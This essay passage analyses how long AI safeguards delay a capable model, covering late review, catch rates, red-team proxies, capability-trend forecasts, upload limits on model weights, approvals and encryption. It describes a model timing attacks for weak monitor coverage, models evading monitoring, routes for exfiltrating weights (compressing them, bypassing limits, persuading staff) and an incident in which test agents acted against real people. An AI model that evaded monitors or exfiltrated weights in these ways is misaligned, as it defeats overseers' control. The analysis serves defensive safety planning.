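### When the review comes late

Ending access usually takes time, because a company with 100 false alarms a day can't shut its model down at every flag. Someone has to confirm that the alarm is real. Suppose the safeguards block every attempt they catch, but the company takes seven days to withdraw access. The model makes seven attempts in that time, and the safeguards have to catch all of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

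1 − 0.95^7 = 30%.

| Time from first catch to loss of access | Chance that any attempt ever gets through |
|---|---|
| Before the next attempt | 5% |
| 7 days | 30% |
| 14 days | 51% |
| 30 days | 79% |
| Access never ends | 100% |

The outcome depends on how many attempts occur before the company acts. Many copies of a model attacking on the same afternoon can therefore have the same effect as a slow response.

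With the monitoring that GovAI describes, the model acts before anyone reviews the transcript, so catching an attempt doesn't block it. If one action is enough to cause the harm, the first attempt succeeds whatever the catch rate, and the 95% is only the chance that the company finds out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models can't cause severe harm covertly, gives an example of how quickly harm can happen. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

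OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions within 30 minutes after they end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That would be fast enough for many harms, but probably not for one like Knight Capital's. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, which is one of the figures that a catch rate leaves out.

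Late review works much better against harm that takes many steps. Suppose a plan needs ten actions, one a day, and the company withdraws access seven days after the first action it catches. The model can finish only if its first three actions all get past the monitor, which has a chance of 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. That chance rises to 5% if the company takes nine days to withdraw access, and to 100% if it takes ten.

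Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report found strong reassurance against harms that would need long, reliable work without detection, and less against one-off actions. But the one in 8,000 figure assumes that the three misses are independent. A monitor that misses one action may miss the next for the same reason, and if a single cause explains all three misses, the chance of missing all three is 5%.

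### Misuse tests, which do have a clock

Developers also have safeguards meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, and testers do measure how long attacks on these safeguards take. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to turn such times into a yearly risk. They record how many harmful requests each red-team member gets answered and how many hours it takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so a separate test estimates how long a banned user would need to get back in, and the evaluators add that time to the clock. The yearly risk is then

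R = a D ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend.

The safeguards change p(t), the chance of success after t days. If someone needs ten days to make all the necessary requests and another 20 to get past the safeguards, their chance of success after 30 days is what it would have been after ten without the safeguards. Anyone who would have given up before then is no longer a threat, so the delay prevents harm even if nobody responds to the attack.

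Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level. They assume that the developer can respond within one month, a figure they call arbitrary. This is much like Schwartau's condition that P must exceed D + R. They leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days.

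Control evaluations could adopt parts of this method, including the allowance for slow responses, but the attempt rate is harder to carry over. The misuse model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts spread evenly over the year, which is a reasonable approximation for many people who don't know each other. But if thousands of copies of one AI model are running, whatever leads one copy to attempt harm may lead the others to do so on the same day. An AI model may also keep trying after a few weeks, when most people would have given up.

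### A model that can choose its moment

The 14-day figure assumed one attempt a day, but a model might do its ordinary work for months and act only when it expected to succeed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues consider this one of the hardest possibilities to rule out.

Suppose a model works normally for 200 days, then attacks on day 201 and gets through on its first attempt. The company has gone more than six months without an incident, but its safeguards did not delay the model at all once it attacked. The 200 days don't count as protection time, because the model, not the barrier, determined how long they lasted.

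We can't infer the attempt rate from the quiet time either. If a model had the same chance of making an attempt each day, and we could see every attempt, 100 days without one would put that chance below 3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model is waiting, its first 100 days look the same whether it will attack on day 101 or never. Waiting may also weaken the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers can become less vigilant during long periods without incidents, and suggest regular simulated attacks to keep them alert.

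A model that chooses when to attack may also face a catch rate below the average. Suppose the safeguards catch 99% of attempts in nine tenths of the situations a model meets, and 59% in the other tenth. Tests spread evenly over all situations would give a catch rate of 95%. A model that recognised the weaker situations and attacked only in them would have a 41% chance of getting through on its first attempt, and ending its access at the first catch wouldn't reduce that chance.

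Evaluators can account for the lower catch rate by letting the red team choose when to attack. This fits the convention in *Safety Cases*, where Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues assume that an untrustworthy model follows its best available strategy. The evaluation would then measure the chance that a well-timed attempt succeeds, which is useful but can't be converted into days. The model's wait is limited only by how long it stays in use, which depends on when the developer replaces it.

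### The red team as a stand-in for a stronger model

Control evaluations can test the whole arrangement at once, including the monitor, the human reviewers and the procedure for withdrawing access. In this respect they are more realistic than timed break-ins such as the Zero Energy test, in which nobody watched the network. They are also useful for a model that misbehaves only rarely. Such a model could pass an ordinary behavioural test and still cause harm later because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, it is used for much longer than it is tested.

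Evaluators can also give the red team advantages that the model lacks. The red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas a model in use would probably lose its access. It can also read the company's security procedures, use tools that the model doesn't have, and get help from less capable AI models that the evaluators trust. UL's testers work with the safe manufacturer's blueprints for much the same reason. If these advantages outweigh the difference in ability between the red team and the next model, the measured catch rate will be lower than the actual rate for the next model too.

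The objection is that nobody knows how much difference the advantages make. Balesni and colleagues say a control evaluation is strong evidence only if the red team is better than the model at getting past the safeguards. They know of no reliable way to show this, and doubt that it can be true for sufficiently capable models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers could defend the assumption for moderately capable models, but say a model that produces superhuman work might also produce plans that no red team has considered. They add that such a model might not be able to devote enough of its computing power to planning an attack, though they are unsure how much this helps.

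There is some evidence that catch rates depend on the attacker. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. The reviewer's accuracy in detecting these attempts depended on the relative strength of the two models. A catch rate therefore applies to a particular pair of attacker and monitor, just as a safe's rating applies to a particular tool kit. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which examines how AI systems in general may become harder to audit and monitor.

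Developers can also improve the monitor, so the catch rate won't necessarily fall with each new model. But improving the monitor takes deliberate work. For safeguards against misuse, the AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences.

Even a moderate fall in the catch rate would matter. If the safeguards caught 80% of a stronger model's attempts instead of 95%, the chance of at least one attempt getting through would rise from 5% to 20% if the model lost access immediately, and from 30% to 79% if that took seven days.

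The red team's successes are also harder to apply to a stronger model than a successful break-in on a test network. If a red team gets past the safeguards with the help of the company's security documents, a more capable model without those documents may still fail. Such advantages do make the red team's failures more informative, so evaluators could run the tests both with and without them. Attacks that work without them should also work for a stronger model that can do everything the red team did, as long as the safeguards stay the same.

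A catch rate should therefore come with a date after which it no longer applies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is supposed to remain valid, and why. DeepMind argued that its model lacked certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation. The reviewers point out that the developer will be working to add some of these abilities because they make a product more useful.

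## Can a trend across models predict the delay against the next one?

Forecasters can use the trend across AI models to estimate roughly when one will be able to get through a barrier, but not how many hours the attack will take. Even a rough date is useful, because owners may need months to replace a network's defences and can't test next year's models yet. They can use results from older models, whose abilities have grown at a fairly regular rate. If the growth continues, an owner can test this year's models, see how far they fall short, and estimate when a later one will get through. AISI similarly tracks the rate to help governments prepare.

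### How evaluators measure a time horizon

Most of these forecasts use a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the hours they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method for software tasks.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, within token and time limits, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

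The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β).

Here H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In an invented example where H is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

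Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend,

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d),

where m is the number of months since the start, H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time.

AISI applies the same method to self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

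### From a doubling time to a date

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks doubled every eight months, which its trends report gives as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

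Other researchers get broadly similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which estimated that rate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

With a doubling time, we can turn a barrier's difficulty into a date. If a barrier would take an expert B hours and the current horizon is H, the wait is

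d × log₂(B/H).

Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours and the barrier would take an expert 32 hours to get through. That is 16 times the horizon, or four doublings.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Wait for a 16-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 39 months |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 23 months |
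| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 17 months |

Progress may have sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If hacking ability has sped up by the same factor, the 19 months become about nine, or anywhere from six to 14. That assumption is very uncertain, because METR was assessing AI progress in general. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

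The forecast date also depends on the starting point, which researchers know less well than the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would move the forecast date by almost six months in either direction.

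Censored runs are part of the problem. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, leaving out people who gave up, so the tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Estimates of a trend's starting point can differ widely, even for the same period. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) reports a June 2025 study in which the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes on hacking tasks. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. The June study used different tasks and allowed only one attempt at each, so both figures could be correct. It found a doubling time of about five months, close to AISI's later estimate. Still, an owner who started from the lower figure would expect a given barrier to last more than a year longer than one who started from AISI's.

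The attacker's budget matters about as much. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the recent rate of progress the study measured, models would take ten months to improve that much, so an attacker willing to pay for five times as many tokens could break in ten months earlier.

### A date is not a delay

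A forecast of 19 months estimates when a model should first get through the barrier reliably, but not P, the number of hours the attack will then take. Both the horizon and the barrier's difficulty are measured in human expert hours, and METR warns that the horizon is not the time an AI model spends on a task. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, but METR doesn't publish the models' times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

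When the trend reaches the 32-hour barrier, the model might therefore need 15 hours or 3 to get past it. That difference matters a great deal in Schwartau's inequality, but a time-horizon chart doesn't show it.

The predicted date also depends on what success rate counts as "reliably". With the invented curve above, a model has a 50% chance of success at a task four times as long as its 80% horizon. Models would therefore reach a 50% chance at a given task two doublings before they reach 80%, which is more than nine months at 4.7 months per doubling. An attacker who can run several copies, or try again the next day, doesn't need an 80% chance on each attempt.

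The curve is also an average over many tasks, and the owner has only one barrier. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zero Energy shows a similar pattern across models. One model failed every attempt, and the next succeeded in every completed run. A trend across many tasks can be smooth even if each barrier falls abruptly, and a particular barrier may fall well before or after the date the trend predicts.

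Expert hours overstate the difficulty of some barriers. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. If an expert needs 32 hours to check 64 machines for a way in, at half an hour each, the barrier is closer to a half-hour task than a 32-hour one. A model with a two-hour horizon could probably already get through it.

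B may also have no reliable value. Somebody has to time experts on the barrier or guess how long they would need, and nobody has published such a time for Zero Energy. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so a forecast for a 32-hour barrier depends on models behaving the same way on tasks much longer than any in the set.

### Extrapolating the hours directly

We could instead extrapolate the measured delay directly, without using the horizon. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about ten weeks later, took 15.4. The delay fell by a factor of 2.8, or about one and a half halvings, so it halved roughly every seven weeks. If that continued for another year, a model would break into the same network in about five minutes.

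There is little reason to believe that figure, because the calculation assumes a constant halving time and other curves pass through the same two points just as well.

| Curve through both medians | Median after ten more weeks |
|---|---|
| Constant halving time | 5.6 hours |
| Steady approach to a minimum of 10 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Straight line | less than zero |

The straight line is absurd because it reaches zero in under six weeks, but the other two curves are reasonable. The ten-hour minimum is invented, and the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5.3 hours, though the median can level off above the time of a single lucky run. Two measurements aren't enough to choose between the curves. A third would at least show whether the second halving took as long as the first.

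The two medians are also imprecise, because they come from only 11 and 12 runs. If the times vary as much as in the exponential model, the results don't rule out that the two AI models are equally fast. The fastest run suggests the times vary less than that. Under the Weibull model with k = 2, where the hazard rate rises steadily, the true ratio between the medians could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 5. The halving time would then be between about 4 and 16 weeks.

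GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the third data point, but it failed every attempt. Extending the trend backwards gives it a median delay of very roughly 90 hours. Failures after 50 hours could fit that figure, but failures after 500 hours would contradict it, so we can't use the failures to test the trend without knowing how long the runs lasted. If GPT-5.6 Sol would never have got in, the delay fell from unlimited to 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and there is no halving time between the two models.

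Even a well-measured trend on Zero Energy would apply only to one network and one company's models. Part of the fall in attack time might come from faster chips, which can't be expected to keep improving at the same rate. The next model may also find a new kind of attack, in which case the trend across earlier models might not predict its time.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Estimated doubling times have mostly become shorter. METR's original estimate was seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. It had suspected a faster rate since 2024, but had only six models to go on. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *metr time horizons now 10x year* describes the faster rate that resulted, tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated doubling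 times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

These revisions are large compared with the forecasts. AISI's own figure fell from 8 to 4.7 months within about three months, which shortened the predicted wait for the barrier in the example by 13 months.

The newest models are the hardest to place on a trend because they complete nearly everything in the test. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR has had the same trouble, and warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. David Rein of METR, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

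Adding harder tasks helps for a while. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But in the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

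Forecasters who relied on the trends have tended to underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Even for this existing model, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference of about 15 months of progress at the recent rate METR measured.

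Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Most forecasters had expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. However, events moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and AI company leaders were also a little too optimistic.

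The Last Ones allows a rough check of the trend for hacking. An expert would need 14 to 20 hours to complete this range, and AISI put the 50% horizon in mid-2025 at just over an hour. Starting from one hour, the horizon had to double about four more times to reach that length. At one doubling every eight months, that would have happened in the first half of 2028, and at one every 4.7 months, in early 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had solved the range by April 2026, and a newer checkpoint soon did so in more than half of its attempts. Both forecasts were too late partly because these runs could use 40 times as many tokens as AISI allows in its horizon tests. An attacker can also use the higher token limit.

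*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the trends greatly overstate models' horizons on real work. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it applied to hacking, a real network could hold out two years longer than a forecast based on test tasks predicts.

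Naam's objection probably doesn't fully apply to network break-ins. Naam's explanation is that test tasks have clear answers and real research is messy. Breaking into a network is somewhere in between, because the attacker faces an unfamiliar system but can usually tell at once whether a stolen password works. The Astra models also solved Zero Energy although nobody had prepared a route for them. Still, Zero Energy had no real users and nobody defending it, so the objection could apply more to a company that watches its network closely.

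A trend across models can also miss a change in how people use them. RAND, an American research institute, gave volunteers a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. Novices and more technical participants almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The user needed no security knowledge and only had to help occasionally when a process got stuck.

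Tests of novices in 2025 would almost all have been censored at eight hours, meaning the novice had not succeeded by then. The next measured delay was under an hour, and the main difference was that the model did the work itself instead of advising a person. Some of the new times may be too short, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model benefit from progress that a different model had left behind. But even if the true delay were several hours, the old estimate would still have been too long, because the model would have succeeded within a time limit at which novices almost always failed.

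### Is a rough trend better than no forecast?

Supporters of these forecasts can reply that an owner who refuses to use a trend is in practice forecasting that next year's attackers will be no better than this year's. The record suggests that this is a worse forecast. The trends often underestimated growth, but assuming no growth would have underestimated it more. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Two months later, even the bottom of the interval for the best model's horizon was above that.

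The reply is convincing for deciding when to test again. Suppose a company orders a break-in test once a year. If the attackers' horizon doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold. Either figure is a reason to test more often, so the company doesn't need to know which is right to make that decision.

The trend is less useful for choosing a replacement date. The estimates for the 16-fold barrier run from about six months, if progress has tripled in speed, to more than three years. If replacing the barrier takes nine months, the owner should start now to be safe, but would make the same decision without the trend, just from believing that the barrier won't last. The middle of the range is a poor basis for planning because replacing the barrier a month late could mean losing everything behind it, while replacing it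 a year early only wastes some money.

A rough trend may be worse than none for estimating the delay in hours. The measured 15.4 hours is already an upper limit for any attacker who can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did, and a careful defender would treat it as one. The extrapolated 5.6 hours is a guess at a median, so even if it is right, half of the attacks would succeed sooner. But because it seems to allow for progress, a defender who needs four hours to detect and stop an attack might wrongly conclude that there is an hour and a half to spare.

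## Does any part of a delay hold however capable the attacker is?

A delay can hold against every attacker if it comes from a fixed limit, such as the capacity of a cable, but only on routes subject to that limit. Any other delay can disappear as soon as an attacker finds a quicker way in.

### The shortest route

An intruder needs only one way in, so protection time is a minimum. Let R(a) be the set of routes that attacker a can find and use, and t_r(a) the time that attacker needs on route r. Then

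P(a) = min t_r(a), over all routes r in R(a).

A more capable attacker can lower P by working faster on the same routes, which tends to happen gradually, or by finding a new route, which happens all at once. In an invented example, a burglar needs 30 minutes to get through the door of a strongroom, 50 to get through the wall and 90 to get through the roof, so P is 30 minutes. Working twice as fast would cut P to 15 minutes, and a new tool that opens the wall in two minutes would cut it to two. If the owner fits a door that holds for an hour, P rises to 50 minutes against the original burglar but stays at two against a burglar with the new tool.

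Thick steel safe doors slowed down burglars who used drills, but early in the twentieth century some began using oxyacetylene torches, which burn through steel. The time a door had held against a drill was a poor guide to how long it would hold against a torch. UL now has separate classes for torch-resistant safes, and a TL-30 rating doesn't cover torches.

Testers can only measure the minimum over the routes they think of, so missing a route can only make their estimate too long. There are often many routes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, studies how to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It identifies 38 ways to attack, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. If 37 of them would take a month and one would take an hour, P is an hour. The list includes only the ways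 the researchers knew about.

The set of usable routes seems to grow from one AI model to the next. AISI reports that on Zero Energy, the two Astra models did original security research and found their own way in, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed.

### A limit on outgoing data

The strongest counterexample is the theft of a very large file. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but first has to get them out of the building. Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte (S) and that the only connection to the outside carries one megabyte per second (b). The transfer takes

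S / b = 10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days.

This figure can be calculated without staging an attack. It's a minimum for every attacker who uses that connection, including AI models that don't exist yet, whereas a failed break-in test gives no minimum for a stronger attacker. Extra copies of the attacker don't shorten the delay, because they all share the same connection. The minimum also holds for an attacker who takes over the developer's computers instantly, because the 11.6 days start only when the data begin to flow.

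Anthropic has put preliminary limits of this kind in place. Its announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, explains that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because a theft would show up as unusual use of the connection and security systems could then block it. The company expects eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed, which applies Schwartau's inequality with a calculated P.

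In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers a stricter version, which limits the total amount of data that leaves the servers. If that limit were smaller than the weights, a thief who controlled every server still couldn't get a full copy out, however long the theft went on. Redwood Research says only that such a limit might be possible.

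An upload limit must also leave room for the replies sent to customers. Rinberg and four co-authors explain that such limits rely on the weights being very large and text outputs small. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens per second, or 5,000 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each. A service sending a million replies at once would need 200 megabytes per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in under an hour and a half. A limit on the rate alone therefore works best for a model with few users, such as one that a company hasn't released yet.

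A thief who wants to avoid notice has to send data more slowly than the limit allows. At 1% of a one-megabyte connection, the theft would take more than three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Watching outgoing data has also helped in practice. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers leaving its research systems, which led it to AI agents that had been acting against real people and organisations during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

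The limit protects only large files. RAND points out in a later report that algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A 100-kilobyte document explaining such an idea would pass through the one-megabyte-per-second connection in a tenth of a second.

### What the 11.6 days assume

The division is correct, but it describes a real theft only if the thief can't bypass the limit, shrink the data or persuade anyone to lift the limit. Any of these could greatly shorten the delay.

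| What goes wrong | Time to move the weights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 days |
| The thief shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size | 2.9 days |
| An administrator agrees to raise the limit tenfold | 28 hours |
| The thief shrinks the weights to a twentieth | 14 hours |
| The limit applies separately to each of 100 servers | 2.8 hours |
| The thief finds an unlimited connection of 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours |

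The size S is hard to estimate because a thief could shrink the model before copying it. Developers routinely do this by storing each number less precisely, and a thief might accept a copy that works slightly worse or runs very slowly. A copy below some size must be useless, but nobody knows that size, and a more capable attacker may be able to get closer to it. A careful defender would therefore use a much smaller S than the size of the file on disk.

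A red team can't improve on the arithmetic, but it can test these assumptions by looking for another connection, trying to shrink the weights without ruining the model, and asking the staff to make an exception. As in any break-in test, if the red team fails, that is evidence only about attackers no more capable than it is, so the shortest-route argument applies to the assumptions too.

Supporters of upload limits can reply that these assumptions are much easier to check than the security of a whole network. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* sees this as the main advantage, because a processor simpler than modern ones can enforce the limit. I find this convincing for the device itself. Engineers can examine every part of a device that only counts bytes, and if its transmitter physically can't send faster than one megabyte per second,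 an administrator has no setting to change. But examining the device doesn't show whether the building has another cable or whether an employee could walk out with a disk.

### Waiting periods and approvals

A rule can set a delay in the same way. Banks have long used time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour even if somebody enters the right combination. Threatening the manager before that hour doesn't help a robber, because the manager can't open the vault either. Burglars can still drill through the door, so the lock sets a minimum delay only for people who try to open it with the combination.

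A company could likewise require 72 hours between a request to copy a model's weights and the copying. An attacker then can't get the weights sooner unless someone can change the clock, approve an exception or copy the weights some other way. But the wait may add less than 72 hours to the attack. An attacker who needs 60 hours for other preparations can make the request first and prepare during the wait, so the attack takes 72 hours rather than 132. The wait is also useless if nobody looks at the request in the meantime.

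Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee a minimum delay, because the person may answer in five minutes or take a day. It mainly lowers the chance that a request succeeds. Anthropic's report on the security measures it designed to protect model weights from non-government attackers lists two-party authorisation, which requires two people to agree to an action, alongside the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both accept one in 400, and ten requests have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one approval. If any explanation that fools one approver also fools the other, the chance rises to 40%.

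More capable models will probably write more convincing explanations, so the one in 20 figure isn't fixed. A company also can't assume that an AI attacker will leave its staff alone. In the test that led to AISI's incident, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. A time lock is more reliable than an approval because there is nobody to persuade, but it also makes the company's own staff wait in an emergency.

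### Encryption

The delay from encryption is also calculated, but the calculation depends on the best method of attack that anyone knows. AES-128, a version of the most widely used cipher, has a 128-bit key, so there are 2^128 possible keys. A computer that tried 10^18 of them per second (an invented speed) would need 11 trillion years to try them all. A computer a million times as fast would still need 11 million years.

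Speed alone therefore helps an attacker very little, but a better method might help much more. Cryptographers say a cipher has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b steps, and they assume that this attack is close to the best possible. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, wrote that research on AES-128 and several other long-studied systems seemed settled enough to support the usual figure of 128 bits. In the terms used for break-in tests, this evidence is a long series of censored runs, because many skilled people looked for a much quicker attack and didn't find one.

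The Register (2011) reported a method that recovers AES keys up to five times faster than trying them all. Cryptographers call a cipher "broken" if any attack is faster than trying every key, but a search that would have taken 11 trillion years would still take about two trillion at that speed.

Newer systems can lose much more security at once. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found with its Claude Mythos model, on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Aumasson (2026) reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack cut the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81.

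| Security estimate | Time at 10^18 steps per second |
|---|---|
| 128 bits | 11 trillion years |
| 108 bits | 10 million years |
| 81 bits | 28 days |

The attack isn't practical at 108 bits, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that HAWK was only a proposal and that the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme closer to adoption. But HAWK itself had not changed, and anyone who had relied on the original figure would have overestimated the delay by a factor of at least a million. Page, in *AI found a weakness*, quotes one explanation, that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a candidate like this.

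AES has had far more attention. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but found nothing that threatens the full cipher. Aumasson thinks this failure may be the more significant result. The failure is reassuring about Mythos, but it doesn't show what a better model would find.

An owner who calculates a delay from published attacks will overestimate it if somebody has a better attack in private. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 5 December 2026) describes warnings from the US National Security Agency and a group of leading companies, which urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. Unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warnings. Mowshowitz says nobody appears to have "cracked" encryption. Separately, Anthropic had published an algorithm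 that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles behind post-quantum systems, but Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, notes that these are not the puzzles that protect data today. A thief who copies encrypted data now can also attack it with any method discovered later.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions about how hard a problem is. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every choice of values takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, stated that for some constant c > 0 every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

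OpenAI's model found a method whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O hides a constant, but log log n grows more slowly than √log n, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0, and ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation and states that an internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

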